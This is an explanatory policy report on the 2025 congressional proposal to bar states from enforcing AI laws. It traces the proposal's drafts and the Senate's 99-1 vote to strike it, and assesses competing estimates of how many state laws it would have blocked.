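# How Many State AI Laws the 2025 Federal Moratorium Would Have Voided

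## What the moratorium said and how the Senate removed it

In the spring of 2025, the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Opponents put the number of enacted laws it would void at 149, at 200 or in the "hundreds". Supporters cited the 1,000 or more bills then pending in state legislatures, which they wanted the moratorium to stop.

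The moratorium was one section of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package at the centre of President Trump's domestic agenda. Its drafters rewrote it several times in seven weeks, and a law that one version would have blocked could be safe under the next. Some of the figures also combine enacted laws with pending ones. For example, Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes a letter in which 40 state attorneys general warned about "hundreds of existing and pending state laws".

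### Why the ban was in a budget bill

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override, or "preempt", state statutes on subjects it has the power to regulate. Many preemptive statutes replace state rules with federal ones, but the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI rules without giving companies any federal rules to follow.

A freestanding preemption bill would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation speeds up bills on spending, revenue or the debt limit and removes the need for a three-fifths majority, according to Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium.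 Because a ban on state laws involves no spending by itself, the Senate's drafters tied theirs to broadband grants. That tie later made it hard to tell which states the ban would have bound.

### The House text

The provision went through six main versions:

| Version | Length | Who could not enforce AI laws | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 11 | 10 years | Every state and locality | None |
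| House-passed, May 22 | 10 years | Every state and locality | None |
| Senate Commerce, June 5 | 10 years | Every state and territory | Broadband grants |
| Senate revision, June 25 | 10 years | Those receiving broadband money after enactment | $500 million or $42.45 billion (disputed) |
| Senate redraft, June 27 | 10 years | Those taking new money, with some doubt left | Mainly the new $500 million |
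| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, end of June | 5 years | Those taking new money | The new $500 million, and perhaps a taker's older grant |

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the first text of the moratorium on May 11. As quoted in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025), it would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

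The House passed its bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported two changes to the moratorium. It now covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempted criminal penalties. The first change probably narrowed the moratorium little, since nearly every commercial AI product crosses state lines, though it might have spared rules on software that a state agency builds for its own use. The second did narrow it, but only provision by provision. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), exempts a provision only "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty. A statute with one criminal clause and ten civil ones would therefore have kept only the criminal clause.

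The ban's reach depended on its definitions. The text took its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI, together with computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques, to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI, and the Senate later added software and applications. The widest term was "automated decision system", which meant any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

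An ordinary statistical credit score fits the definition, though few people would call it AI. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Goodwin expected the definition to affect oversight in finance, insurance, education and healthcare. Searching state codes for "artificial intelligence" would miss some of the laws the text covered.

The text then protected certain laws from the ban. To qualify under the main exception, a law had to meet these conditions:

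- Its "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that adoption became easier.
- It imposed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax or anything else), unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treated non-AI systems with comparable functions in the same manner.
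- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The word "and" joins the exception's conditions, so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. The exception would then not protect an ordinary anti-discrimination statute, whose purpose is unrelated to helping AI, even though the clause on generally applicable laws seems written for such statutes. The statute might still survive on the ground that it does not regulate AI in the first place. A court could also have rejected the literal reading because it leaves that clause with so little effect. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* predicted that courts would have to decide which laws the moratorium blocked.

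The operative verb in every draft was "enforce". The provision would not have repealed any statute or stopped legislatures from passing new ones, although IAPP described it as a ban on "enacting and enforcing" AI regulations. A blocked law would have stayed in the state code, and the state could have enforced it again once the term ended. "Voided" is therefore a loose word for a ten-year loss of the power to enforce a law. The ban also named only states and their political subdivisions, so it was arguable whether it covered private lawsuits under state AI laws.

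### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released its own text on June 5. It kept the ten-year term and moved the ban into the statute behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet connections. The advocacy group TCAI reproduces the draft in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The draft removed the exemption for criminal penalties. Its clause on generally applicable laws no longer required equal treatment of AI and comparable systems, and its only example was "a body of common law", meaning judge-made law such as negligence law.

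On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, found that the provision could stay in the bill under the Byrd Rule, according to Tech Policy Press. Two days later Axios (2025) reported that the approved text replaced "moratorium" with "temporary pause". The committee published this revision on June 25, with $500 million in new funding for BEAD and AI infrastructure.

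According to the Center for American Progress, Bloomberg reported on June 26 that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the revision might break the rules despite its earlier approval, and had advised a rewrite. The redraft came out on June 27.

### Every state, or only the states that took the money?

Sources disagree about whom the Senate's ban would have bound, partly because they describe different drafts.

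The June 5 text supports the wider reading. One subsection barred any "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws for ten years, whether or not it had accepted any funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) explains that the term means a state or territory. A separate subsection withheld BEAD money from any state or territory that violated the ban. As worded, the funding condition was an additional penalty, and the ban already applied to all of them. Tech Policy Press, however, summarised the same draft as binding states "if they receive funding".

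The June 25 revision, by contrast, bound only entities to which BEAD amounts "are obligated on or after" the date of enactment. (Obligating money means legally committing it to a recipient, which can happen long before it is paid out.) Cruz said that the condition applied only to the new $500 million and that states were free to decline the money. Insurance Journal (2025) also described the Senate version as a limit on access to the new fund.

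The Center for American Progress argued from the draft's wording that the condition could reach the whole $42.45 billion. The draft referred to money under "this section", which is the BEAD statute itself. Every state would have had to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying, and the Commerce Department could have taken back grants from a state that was not. No state had yet received its full award. The Center also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, as writing that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which is hard to reconcile with an optional programme.

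According to the Center, the June 27 redraft dealt with nearly all of these problems. But on June 30, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, still said that all $42.45 billion could be at stake, and Cruz still denied it, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

The number of laws the ban would have voided depends heavily on which states it covered. If it bound every state, or if every state had to accept it to keep its broadband grant, the number would be a national count of affected laws. If it bound only the states that chose to take new money, the number would be the total of affected laws in those states, which could not be known in advance and could be as low as zero.

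The pressure to sign up would also have differed between the two funds. After a $25 million set-aside, the new fund came to $475 million, or about $9.5 million a state if fifty states had shared it equally. The older fund, divided the same way, comes to about $850 million a state. A state with many AI laws might well turn down the smaller sum but would find it much harder to turn down the larger one.

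### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the Senate language would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. In the last days of June she and Cruz agreed on a replacement, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full as amendment No. 2602.

The replacement cut the term to five years and applied the ban only to states that received part of the new $500 million. If a state accepted any of that money and then violated the ban, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded to" the state, a phrase that isn't limited to the new money. A state that declined the new money seems to have been safe, but one that accepted it may have risked its older grant too. This partly explains why Cruz and Cantwell read the same text so differently.

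The revised text also replaced "and" with "or" in the exceptions, so a law could now qualify either by easing the use of AI or by imposing no requirements on AI except under federal law or a generally applicable law. The condition on fees still applied in both cases. The text also gave more examples of generally applicable laws: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

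These exemptions were narrower than the list of subjects suggests. The subjects were listed as examples of generally applicable laws, so a law written only for AI, such as one on chatbots that children use, might not have been exempt even though child safety was on the list. A listed law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The text did not define that phrase, so nobody could have said before the first lawsuits how many child-safety laws would meet the requirement.

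### The vote of July 1

The deal collapsed on June 30, during the long series of amendment votes near the end of the reconciliation debate. By then, Cruz's proposal had drawn opposition from 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Some groups also rejected the compromise, including the United Church of Christ's media ministry, whose statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

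Cruz told the Senate that the agreement would have passed easily but that "the other side backed out" a couple of hours earlier. He withdrew No. 2602. He added that many colleagues would prefer not to vote, and suggested adopting Blackburn's rival amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn conceded "problems with the language" of the compromise. She argued that states had acted on online privacy and the use of performers' likenesses while Congress had failed to pass laws on either, and she asked for a recorded vote.

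The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. Cruz voted with the majority, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The Congressional Record lists the vote under June 30, the day the sitting began, but *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, puts it at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1.

The Senate struck section 40012 as it stood before a proposed five-year compromise, although accounts differ on whether the ban it struck was for ten years or five. Blackburn's amendment, No. 2814, contains one instruction: "Strike section 40012." The five-year text would have replaced that section, but Cruz withdrew it before any vote, so it never entered the bill. Cantwell's statement after the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*,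 describes the section as a ten-year moratorium, as does EPIC.

The 99–1 vote does not confirm the opponents' figures or any other count of the laws at stake. The amendment contains no number, and in the speeches before the roll call, neither Cruz nor Blackburn said how many laws were at stake. Senators also had different reasons for their votes. Blackburn spoke of children and entertainers, Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Cruz voted to remove a provision he had promoted for weeks. A senator could have voted to strike the section whether it threatened 20 laws or 200. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of laws that would now stay in force at "nearly 100", below any of the opponents' figures, but the vote is no better evidence for that number than for 149.

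Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the moratorium, but the push for preemption continued. Inside Privacy reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee where the provision began, had already promised to keep trying. In late 2025 Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Unlike an act of Congress, such an order cannot by itself override a state statute. A March 2026 White House framework again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and a June 2026 draft set the term of preemption at three years. Each proposal is worded differently, so counts made for the 2025 moratorium do not apply to the later ones.

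## How to tell whether a state law would have been blocked

No version of the moratorium listed the state laws it would block, so anyone counting them has to compare each law with the moratorium's wording by answering six questions. It is safer to answer them for each provision than for the law as a whole, because the moratorium could block some parts of a law and not others.

1. Does the provision limit, restrict or otherwise regulate an AI model, an AI system or an automated decision system? If not, the moratorium does not touch it.
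2. Has that system "entered into interstate commerce"? Every version after the House committee's text of May 11 has this condition.
3. Is the law's main purpose and effect to ease the use of AI, for example by speeding up permits or purchasing?
4. If the law places a requirement on AI, does that requirement come from federal law or from a generally applicable law?
5. Does breaking the provision carry a criminal penalty? Only the House-passed version exempts it for that reason.
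6. Does the version in question have special terms, such as the Blackburn-Cruz list of protected subjects and its test of "undue or disproportionate burden"?

Colorado's SB 24-205 is an easy case because it regulates AI directly and no version of the moratorium had an exemption that fits it. The law requires developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It mostly covers AI in commercial products, and its purpose is not to ease AI use. Its duties apply only to AI, and it enforces them through civil liability.

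Before the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, the moratorium's text joined its exceptions with "and," which literally meant that a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. Most analysts treated them as separate exemptions, as does the worked table below. Under the literal reading, the moratorium would have blocked far more laws.

### Two attempts to sort the laws

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on June 6, 2025, is the most detailed public assessment of individual laws. It rates the chance that the House-passed text or the Senate's June 5 text would void each of sixteen enacted laws from five policy areas.

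| Policy area | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Illinois HB 3773, Utah SB 149 | Texas HB 4 | None |
| Government use | None | Maine LD 1585 | California SB 896, New Hampshire HB 1688 |
| Children's online safety | None | New York SB 7694A, Connecticut SB 3, Utah SB 194 | None |
| Developer and deployer duties | Colorado SB 24-205, Illinois HB 2557, California SB 942 | None | None |
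| Generative AI harms | California AB 2013 | Wisconsin AB 664, Virginia HB 2124, Tennessee SB 2096 (the ELVIS Act) | None |

The six "likely" laws impose duties aimed at AI, such as telling job applicants that AI will assess their video interviews or publishing details of training data. The eight "possible" laws regulate subjects that overlap with AI, such as profiling, social media feeds or faked recordings. Haykel rated two laws "unlikely" because they govern state agencies and don't appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce.

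*The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the group opposed the moratorium and has received money from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. The group had a reason to rate many laws as likely to be blocked, yet it gave that rating to fewer than half of its sixteen examples. That share may not hold for all state AI laws, because Haykel chose them as case studies, not at random.

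MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, sorted kinds of law in late June instead of rating single statutes:

- Almost certainly blocked: comprehensive laws like Colorado's, rules for particular uses (chatbot disclosure, hiring, insurance reviews, rent-setting), and the AI-specific parts of privacy laws.
- Likely blocked: limits on recommendation algorithms for children, and laws on self-driving cars, political deepfakes, digital replicas and facial recognition.
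- Probably allowed: incentives and training programmes for AI, generally applicable laws, and laws guiding state agencies' own use of AI.

Haykel and MultiState agree on the clearest cases but differ on those in between. All eight laws that Haykel rates "possible" seem to belong to kinds that MultiState expected the moratorium to block. Maine's is hard to classify because it restricts public officials' use of facial recognition. Limits on facial recognition would likely be blocked, but limits on public officials would probably be allowed. Of the same sixteen laws, the moratorium would therefore block six if only Haykel's "likely" ratings count, and thirteen or fourteen under MultiState's categories, depending on how Maine's is classified.

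### Seven laws under four texts

The next table shows how likely each text was to block a law in the states it applied to. The Senate's June drafts share a column because they differed mainly in which states they covered. Where an entry names a source, that source assessed the law or that kind of law. A dagger (†) marks an answer based on applying the text's wording to the law.

| Law | House committee, May 11 | House-passed, May 22 | Senate drafts, June 5–27 | Blackburn-Cruz |
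|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (high-risk AI) | Likely † | Likely: Haykel | Likely: Haykel, MultiState | Likely † |
| Illinois HB 3773 (AI in employment) | Likely † | Likely: Haykel | Likely: Haykel, MultiState | Likely † |
| Utah SB 149 (AI disclosure and liability) | Likely † | Likely: Haykel | Likely: Haykel, MultiState | Likely † |
| Texas HB 4 (opt-out from profiling only) | Likely † | Possible: Haykel | Possible: Haykel. Likely: MultiState | Possible † |
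| Tennessee ELVIS Act (voice and likeness) | Possible † | Possible: Haykel. Criminal part safe † | Possible: Haykel. Likely: MultiState | Possible † |
| Utah HB 238 (AI-generated child abuse imagery) | Possible † | Unlikely † | Possible †. Unlikely: MultiState | Possible † |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 (state agencies) | Possible † | Unlikely: Haykel | Unlikely: Haykel, MultiState | Unclear † |

Whether a state law would have been blocked can depend on the version of the moratorium. Utah HB 238, for example, extends the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The House-passed text protected criminal provisions, but the Senate's drafts did not. Alvarez (2025) therefore points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the Senate "could have" preempted the Utah law. MultiState, however, counted child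 sexual abuse laws as generally applicable and therefore safe.

That disagreement depends partly on how a court treats amendments. Utah added AI images to an existing crime, and a court could look at the addition alone, which concerns AI, or at the whole offence, which doesn't. Haykel raises this problem for the ELVIS Act, which amended Tennessee's older law on name and likeness. It applies equally to Illinois HB 3773, which amends the state's Human Rights Act. If a court looked at the whole Act, the ban on discriminatory uses of AI might survive because the Act bans many other forms of discrimination, but the duty to notify workers about AI would still be hard to save.

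### Laws on government use

Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, counted a Kentucky law as "blocked" in its *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*. The law requires disclosure when the government uses AI in decisions that affect a person's life. But Haykel and MultiState expected most laws of this type to survive.

The disagreement comes from the phrase "entered into interstate commerce". Haykel asks whether the state law regulates AI in connection with interstate commerce, but in the moratorium's text the phrase describes the AI system. An agency that licenses a chatbot from a company in another state is using a product that has entered interstate commerce, even if the state law restricts only the agency.

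*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) follows the wording more closely. Senator Cantwell expects states to keep their rules for AI they develop themselves and to lose those for commercial AI they buy or use. The summary lists New Hampshire's law among those that would be blocked, along with a Maryland law that bars agencies from buying AI systems that fail its requirements.

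On the other side, Alvarez, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, protects a state's control of its own administration. A court might have read the phrase narrowly to avoid that conflict. The practical loss would also have been smaller than for laws that bind companies, because a state could still have told its agencies not to buy the software.

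Including or excluding laws on states' internal use of AI can change a count substantially. In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis of the May 11 text, Zweifel-Keegan put the number of these laws in the "dozens" and called the intended effect on them "less clear".

### Privacy and social media laws

Few privacy laws are specifically about AI, but many let people opt out of profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person. Cantwell's summary lists 17 states with such a right. Including these laws can therefore raise a count by as many as 17, although most of each statute would survive, according to the summary.

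Texas HB 4 lets people opt out of "solely automated" profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant effects. Under the moratorium, a program that scores loan applicants is an automated decision system, as is an ordinary credit score. The House-passed exception for generally applicable laws doesn't help the opt-out much, because it requires a law to treat non-AI systems with comparable functions the same way. There may be few such systems, since most software that profiles people automatically is already an automated decision system and a human loan officer is not a "system" in the ordinary sense.

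Haykel still rated the law only "possible", because a court might limit the ban to laws whose title or main focus is AI. But he thought this reading would conflict with the text's plain meaning.

Social media laws raise the same problem. New York's SB 7694A restricts addictive algorithmic feeds for minors, and a feed consists largely of recommendations, one of the outputs named in the definition. It is less clear whether suggesting the next video "materially influences" a human decision. Haykel doubted that Congress meant to target these laws but thought the wording could cover them. Parts of them should still fall outside the moratorium. For example, Utah's SB 194 also bans autoplay and infinite scroll for minors, and neither feature needs to score, classify or recommend anything.

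Cantwell did not think that the mention of child online safety in the Blackburn-Cruz text would save these statutes. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, she argued that rules on harmful algorithms necessarily regulate the systems behind them, so companies would call the burden "undue". She also listed robocall laws, including a 1981 Arkansas ban on automated telemarketing calls. That addition is less convincing, because a machine that dials numbers in sequence and plays a recording doesn't obviously use data analytics or influence a human decision.

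### Deepfake laws aimed at users

Many deepfake laws regulate the person who publishes a fake, not the company whose software made it. Wisconsin's AB 664, for example, requires a disclosure in paid political messages that contain synthetic media. Haykel noted that a court might see this as regulating AI's outputs and not AI itself. If so, the law would pass the test at the first question.

The moratorium covered laws "limiting" or "restricting" AI systems as well as laws regulating them, and a ban on one use of a tool arguably restricts the tool. But few would call a law against forging cheques a regulation of printers, even though it limits what people may do with them. A law that applies to any misleading edit, however it was made, would have had a better chance of surviving than one that applies only to edits made with AI.

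According to Cantwell's summary, the moratorium would have blocked civil election-deepfake laws in Washington, Montana and Arizona. Under the House-passed text, the outcome could depend on the type of penalty, because the moratorium would have blocked a law that punished a deepfake with civil fines but not one that made the same conduct a crime.

The ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses in Tennessee, was the most contested example. Public Citizen listed it as "voided". Cruz insisted that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Both statements treat the Act as a single rule, but it contains at least two:

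- One clause forbids the unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes that it isn't limited to AI, which makes it look generally applicable.
- Another makes people liable for distributing an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission, in the Tennessee General Assembly's enacted text. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this clause as squarely aimed at those behind AI platforms.

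Violating either clause is also a Class A misdemeanour, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The exemption the House passed would therefore have preserved at least criminal enforcement, and Tennessee could have argued that it also preserved civil claims over the same conduct.

Blackburn obtained the later exemption for name, image, voice and likeness partly to protect this Act. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI thought the exemption would probably fail to do so. They argued that the Act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, and that a comma before "that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden" makes the phrase apply to every subject on the list. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejects that reading and treats the list as clarifying protection that such laws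 already had. The wording favours Arnold and Bullock on the burden test, but a court might still have found the Act's clause on using a voice light enough to pass, since it also covers human impersonators.

### The narrow reading and the broad reading

Supporters of the moratorium generally read it as a ban on laws that single out AI. Frazier and Thierer give the fullest version of this reading in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (R Street Institute, 2025). They expected consumer protection, civil rights and most privacy laws to remain in force, with only AI-specific additions blocked. If the wording was ambiguous, they argued, courts might apply the presumption against preemption, under which a federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to.

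The presumption against preemption protects state laws less than it seems to. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that lawyers dispute whether it applies when Congress has written an express ban, as it had here. The moratorium's text also covers "any law or regulation" that regulates AI, and doesn't require the law to target AI specifically.

It can be hard to tell whether a general law would have been blocked. One suggestion for states is to pass a stronger general law covering "all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of a law on AI discrimination in lending. But automated decision systems are one of the three things the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating, so the general law could have been blocked too.

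In *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, civil rights lawyer Brody (2025) reads the House-passed text the opposite way. Brody argues that almost all computing involves "data analytics", that almost any output is "simplified", and that any useful output "materially" influences a decision. On this reading, any meaningful use of a computer counts as an automated decision system. Brody also argues that applying a general law to a computer regulates the computer, so the moratorium would threaten contract law, fraud suits and even a school's ban on smartphones.

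Brody is right about the "and" in the exceptions, and Brody's argument about private lawsuits also has merit. Brody points out that in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, a libel case between private parties, the Supreme Court treated a state court's application of state law as state action. By the same reasoning, a court that awarded damages under a state AI law might be "enforcing" it for the state.

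Brody reads each condition in the definition too broadly, so that it excludes almost nothing. A court would probably assume that Congress wrote the conditions to exclude something. For instance, a classroom phone ban regulates pupils' use of a device whether or not the device runs an automated decision system.

Even under the narrow reading, the moratorium would have blocked Colorado's law and the other five that Haykel rated "likely", since all of them place duties specifically on AI. The readings differ on privacy, social media and deepfake laws, and on older statutes that don't mention AI.

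Only courts could have settled those cases. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) found no precedent that did much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI, and expected courts to disagree. Arnold and Bullock thought that any company facing enforcement could have sued to stop it, so the disputes would have started quickly. Brody expected them to take at least five to ten years to resolve, by which time the five-year version of the moratorium would have expired.

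## Estimates of the enacted laws at risk

Of the opponents' three figures, 200 comes from a Public Citizen list with slightly more than 200 entries, 149 comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, and "hundreds" comes from 40 state attorneys general.

Supporters tended to dispute the moratorium's scope instead of offering a count. For example, the American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* interprets the ban as covering only laws that "directly control the architecture, design, or training" of AI models. The number would be very small under that interpretation, but the moratorium's wording had no such limit.

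### Public Citizen's list

Public Citizen published its list as a spreadsheet in June 2025, after the Senate Commerce Committee released its moratorium text on June 5. The group's press release describes the list as "preliminary" and "not exhaustive" and gives no total. The figure of 200 spread mainly through press reports such as Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), which cited the group's analysis for "at least 200 automation-related laws". "Automation-related" is broader than "AI-related", and the article mentions autonomous-vehicle rules, which some other counts leave out.

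The entries may not all have been enacted laws. The release refers to safeguards that legislatures "have passed", and the four state laws it names hold up fairly well as examples. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a later survey of enacted laws, includes the Utah and Tennessee laws, as well as a Kentucky law that appears to be the one Public Citizen describes. The fourth, from North Dakota, requires a human to review insurers' prior-authorization decisions, and Hayden found at least seven states with similar laws. But four prominent examples are weak evidence about 200 entries, so it is safer to treat the figure as the length of a list than as a number of enacted laws.

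The count also depends on whether a list treats an act and its later additions as one law. Public Citizen credits Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act with safeguards for mental health chatbots, while Hayden attributes them to a separate statute, HB 452, passed a year later. Listing each amending bill separately produces a higher count.

Public Citizen wrote the list for the ten-year Senate text. The release's claim that bans on deepfake pornography would be "all gone" fits that text better than the House-passed one, which exempted criminal penalties. On June 30, Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) linked to the same spreadsheet as a list of laws affected by the five-year compromise. The group argued that the burden test made the new exemptions meaningless. That may be right for many laws, but a law-by-law assessment would at least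 have marked laws on the exempted subjects as less certain to be affected.

### Where 149 might come from

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, opposed the moratorium. On June 27, it warned in *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) that the ban could stop enforcement of "more than 149 existing laws" passed since 2019 in over 40 states and the District of Columbia. It gave no source for the number, and the number's origin cannot be traced.

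The most likely source of the Center's count is the set of yearly lists kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which the Center used for another finding in the same article. In *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn tabulated those lists for 2019 to 2024. They counted 888 proposed bills, of which states approved 142, seven fewer than the Center's number. Their figures show approvals in 43 states, which fits the Center's "over 40", but none in the District of Columbia, which the Center includes.

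If 149 did come from the NCSL lists, it includes many measures that the moratorium would have left alone. Fifteen of the 142 were "adopted" and not enacted. Legislatures adopt resolutions, such as California's endorsement of a set of AI principles, and these contain nothing to enforce. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn also sorted the approved measures by topic, and a measure could have several:

- 52 dealt with government use of AI.
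- 36 set up studies, task forces or oversight bodies.
- 23 dealt with private-sector use.
- 22 provided funding.

Laws that only create a task force or fund research don't regulate AI, so the moratorium would not have voided them.

The figure would also be out of date. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, the NCSL said that 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 measures in the latest session year, apparently 2025. Adding even half of those to 142 gives more than 190. A figure of 149 would therefore leave out most laws from the spring of 2025 as well as wrongly counting studies and budgets, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

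The Brennan Center article also reports, less precisely, that since 2019 states have passed "over a hundred laws that create safeguards" against AI threats. These laws are closer to the kind the moratorium would have blocked, but the article gives no source for this figure either.

### The attorneys general's "hundreds"

The attorneys general wrote in May about the House's version, and their "hundreds" counts both existing and pending laws. More than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending then, so the statement would have been true even if the moratorium had blocked only a handful of enacted laws. It therefore doesn't show that hundreds of laws already in force were at risk. In the letter, excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the attorneys general also wrote that some existing laws had been "on the books for many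 years", which suggests that they were also thinking of older statutes that AI trackers would miss.

Other opponents used smaller numbers. On the same page, the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, says the moratorium would block "dozens" of laws. It also mentions nearly 50 policies on AI and children's online safety that its trade programme had identified, but these too were "either passed or proposed".

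### Few of these laws bind developers

The Brennan Center also found that most of the main laws on the NCSL lists regulate people who abuse AI, and few deal with how companies develop or design it. For example, the Center noted that 25 states had laws on AI in political campaigns, including limits on deceptive media. Only a "modest number" of state laws placed meaningful restraints on developers and AI companies.

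If few state laws burden AI companies, suspending all of them brings those companies little relief. This weakens the main argument for the moratorium, which was that a patchwork of state laws burdens the companies and slows them down in competition with China. Supporters could answer that one strict law in a large state can shape a product sold nationally, and that the moratorium was also meant to stop future laws. Neither answer is a reason to suspend a law against misleading campaign videos.

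The finding doesn't reduce the number of laws the moratorium would have affected, because it applied to laws that regulated AI regardless of who bore the cost. A rule requiring campaigns to label their deepfakes costs developers almost nothing, yet MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) lists such rules among those likely to be blocked. The moratorium could thus have suspended well over 100 laws while relieving developers of only a few.

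The count of 149 holds only if the ban extended to laws about users, which the Brennan Center called unclear. If courts had limited the ban to laws aimed at developers and providers, the Center's finding implies that the total would have been far lower.

### A check against 276 enacted laws

Hayden's survey, published by the Institute for Family Studies in April 2026, is a useful check because it sorts the laws by subject. It covers 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, drawn mainly from NCSL and MultiState data. The Institute, a think tank that studies marriage and family life, criticises broad preemption but accepts that narrow preemption could be useful. Hayden was responding to the White House's 2026 complaints about a patchwork of state laws, not counting the laws that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked.

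A law can appear in several of the survey's categories. The counts for the eight main categories add up to 387, which is 111 more than the number of laws, so adding or subtracting these counts gives only rough results.

The low estimate is 33, the number of laws with rules specific to developers or deployers. These laws come from only 12 states, and the moratorium would have blocked them on almost any reading.

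Even 33 is too high for July 1, 2025, the day of the Senate vote. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) examined the same kinds of mandate, and Hayden cites it for a count of 26 laws enacted in 2025 alone that directly regulated AI companies. If the two counts used the same standard, only seven of the 33 date from 2023 and 2024. Seven is plausible, since five of the six laws that Haykel rated "likely" to be voided date from 2024. Several of the best-known laws of 2025 were enacted after the vote, including California's SB 53 on frontier models, its SB 243 on companion chatbots, and New York's RAISE Act. The low figure for the day of the vote is therefore between seven and the high twenties.

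**The high figure is about 209.** It includes every category in which most laws at least arguably regulate AI:

| Category in Hayden's survey | Laws |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 82 |
| Consumer protection (high-risk decisions, chatbots, privacy, transparency) | 69 |
| Health care | 25 |
| Voice and likeness, contracts, ownership and legal personhood | 17 |
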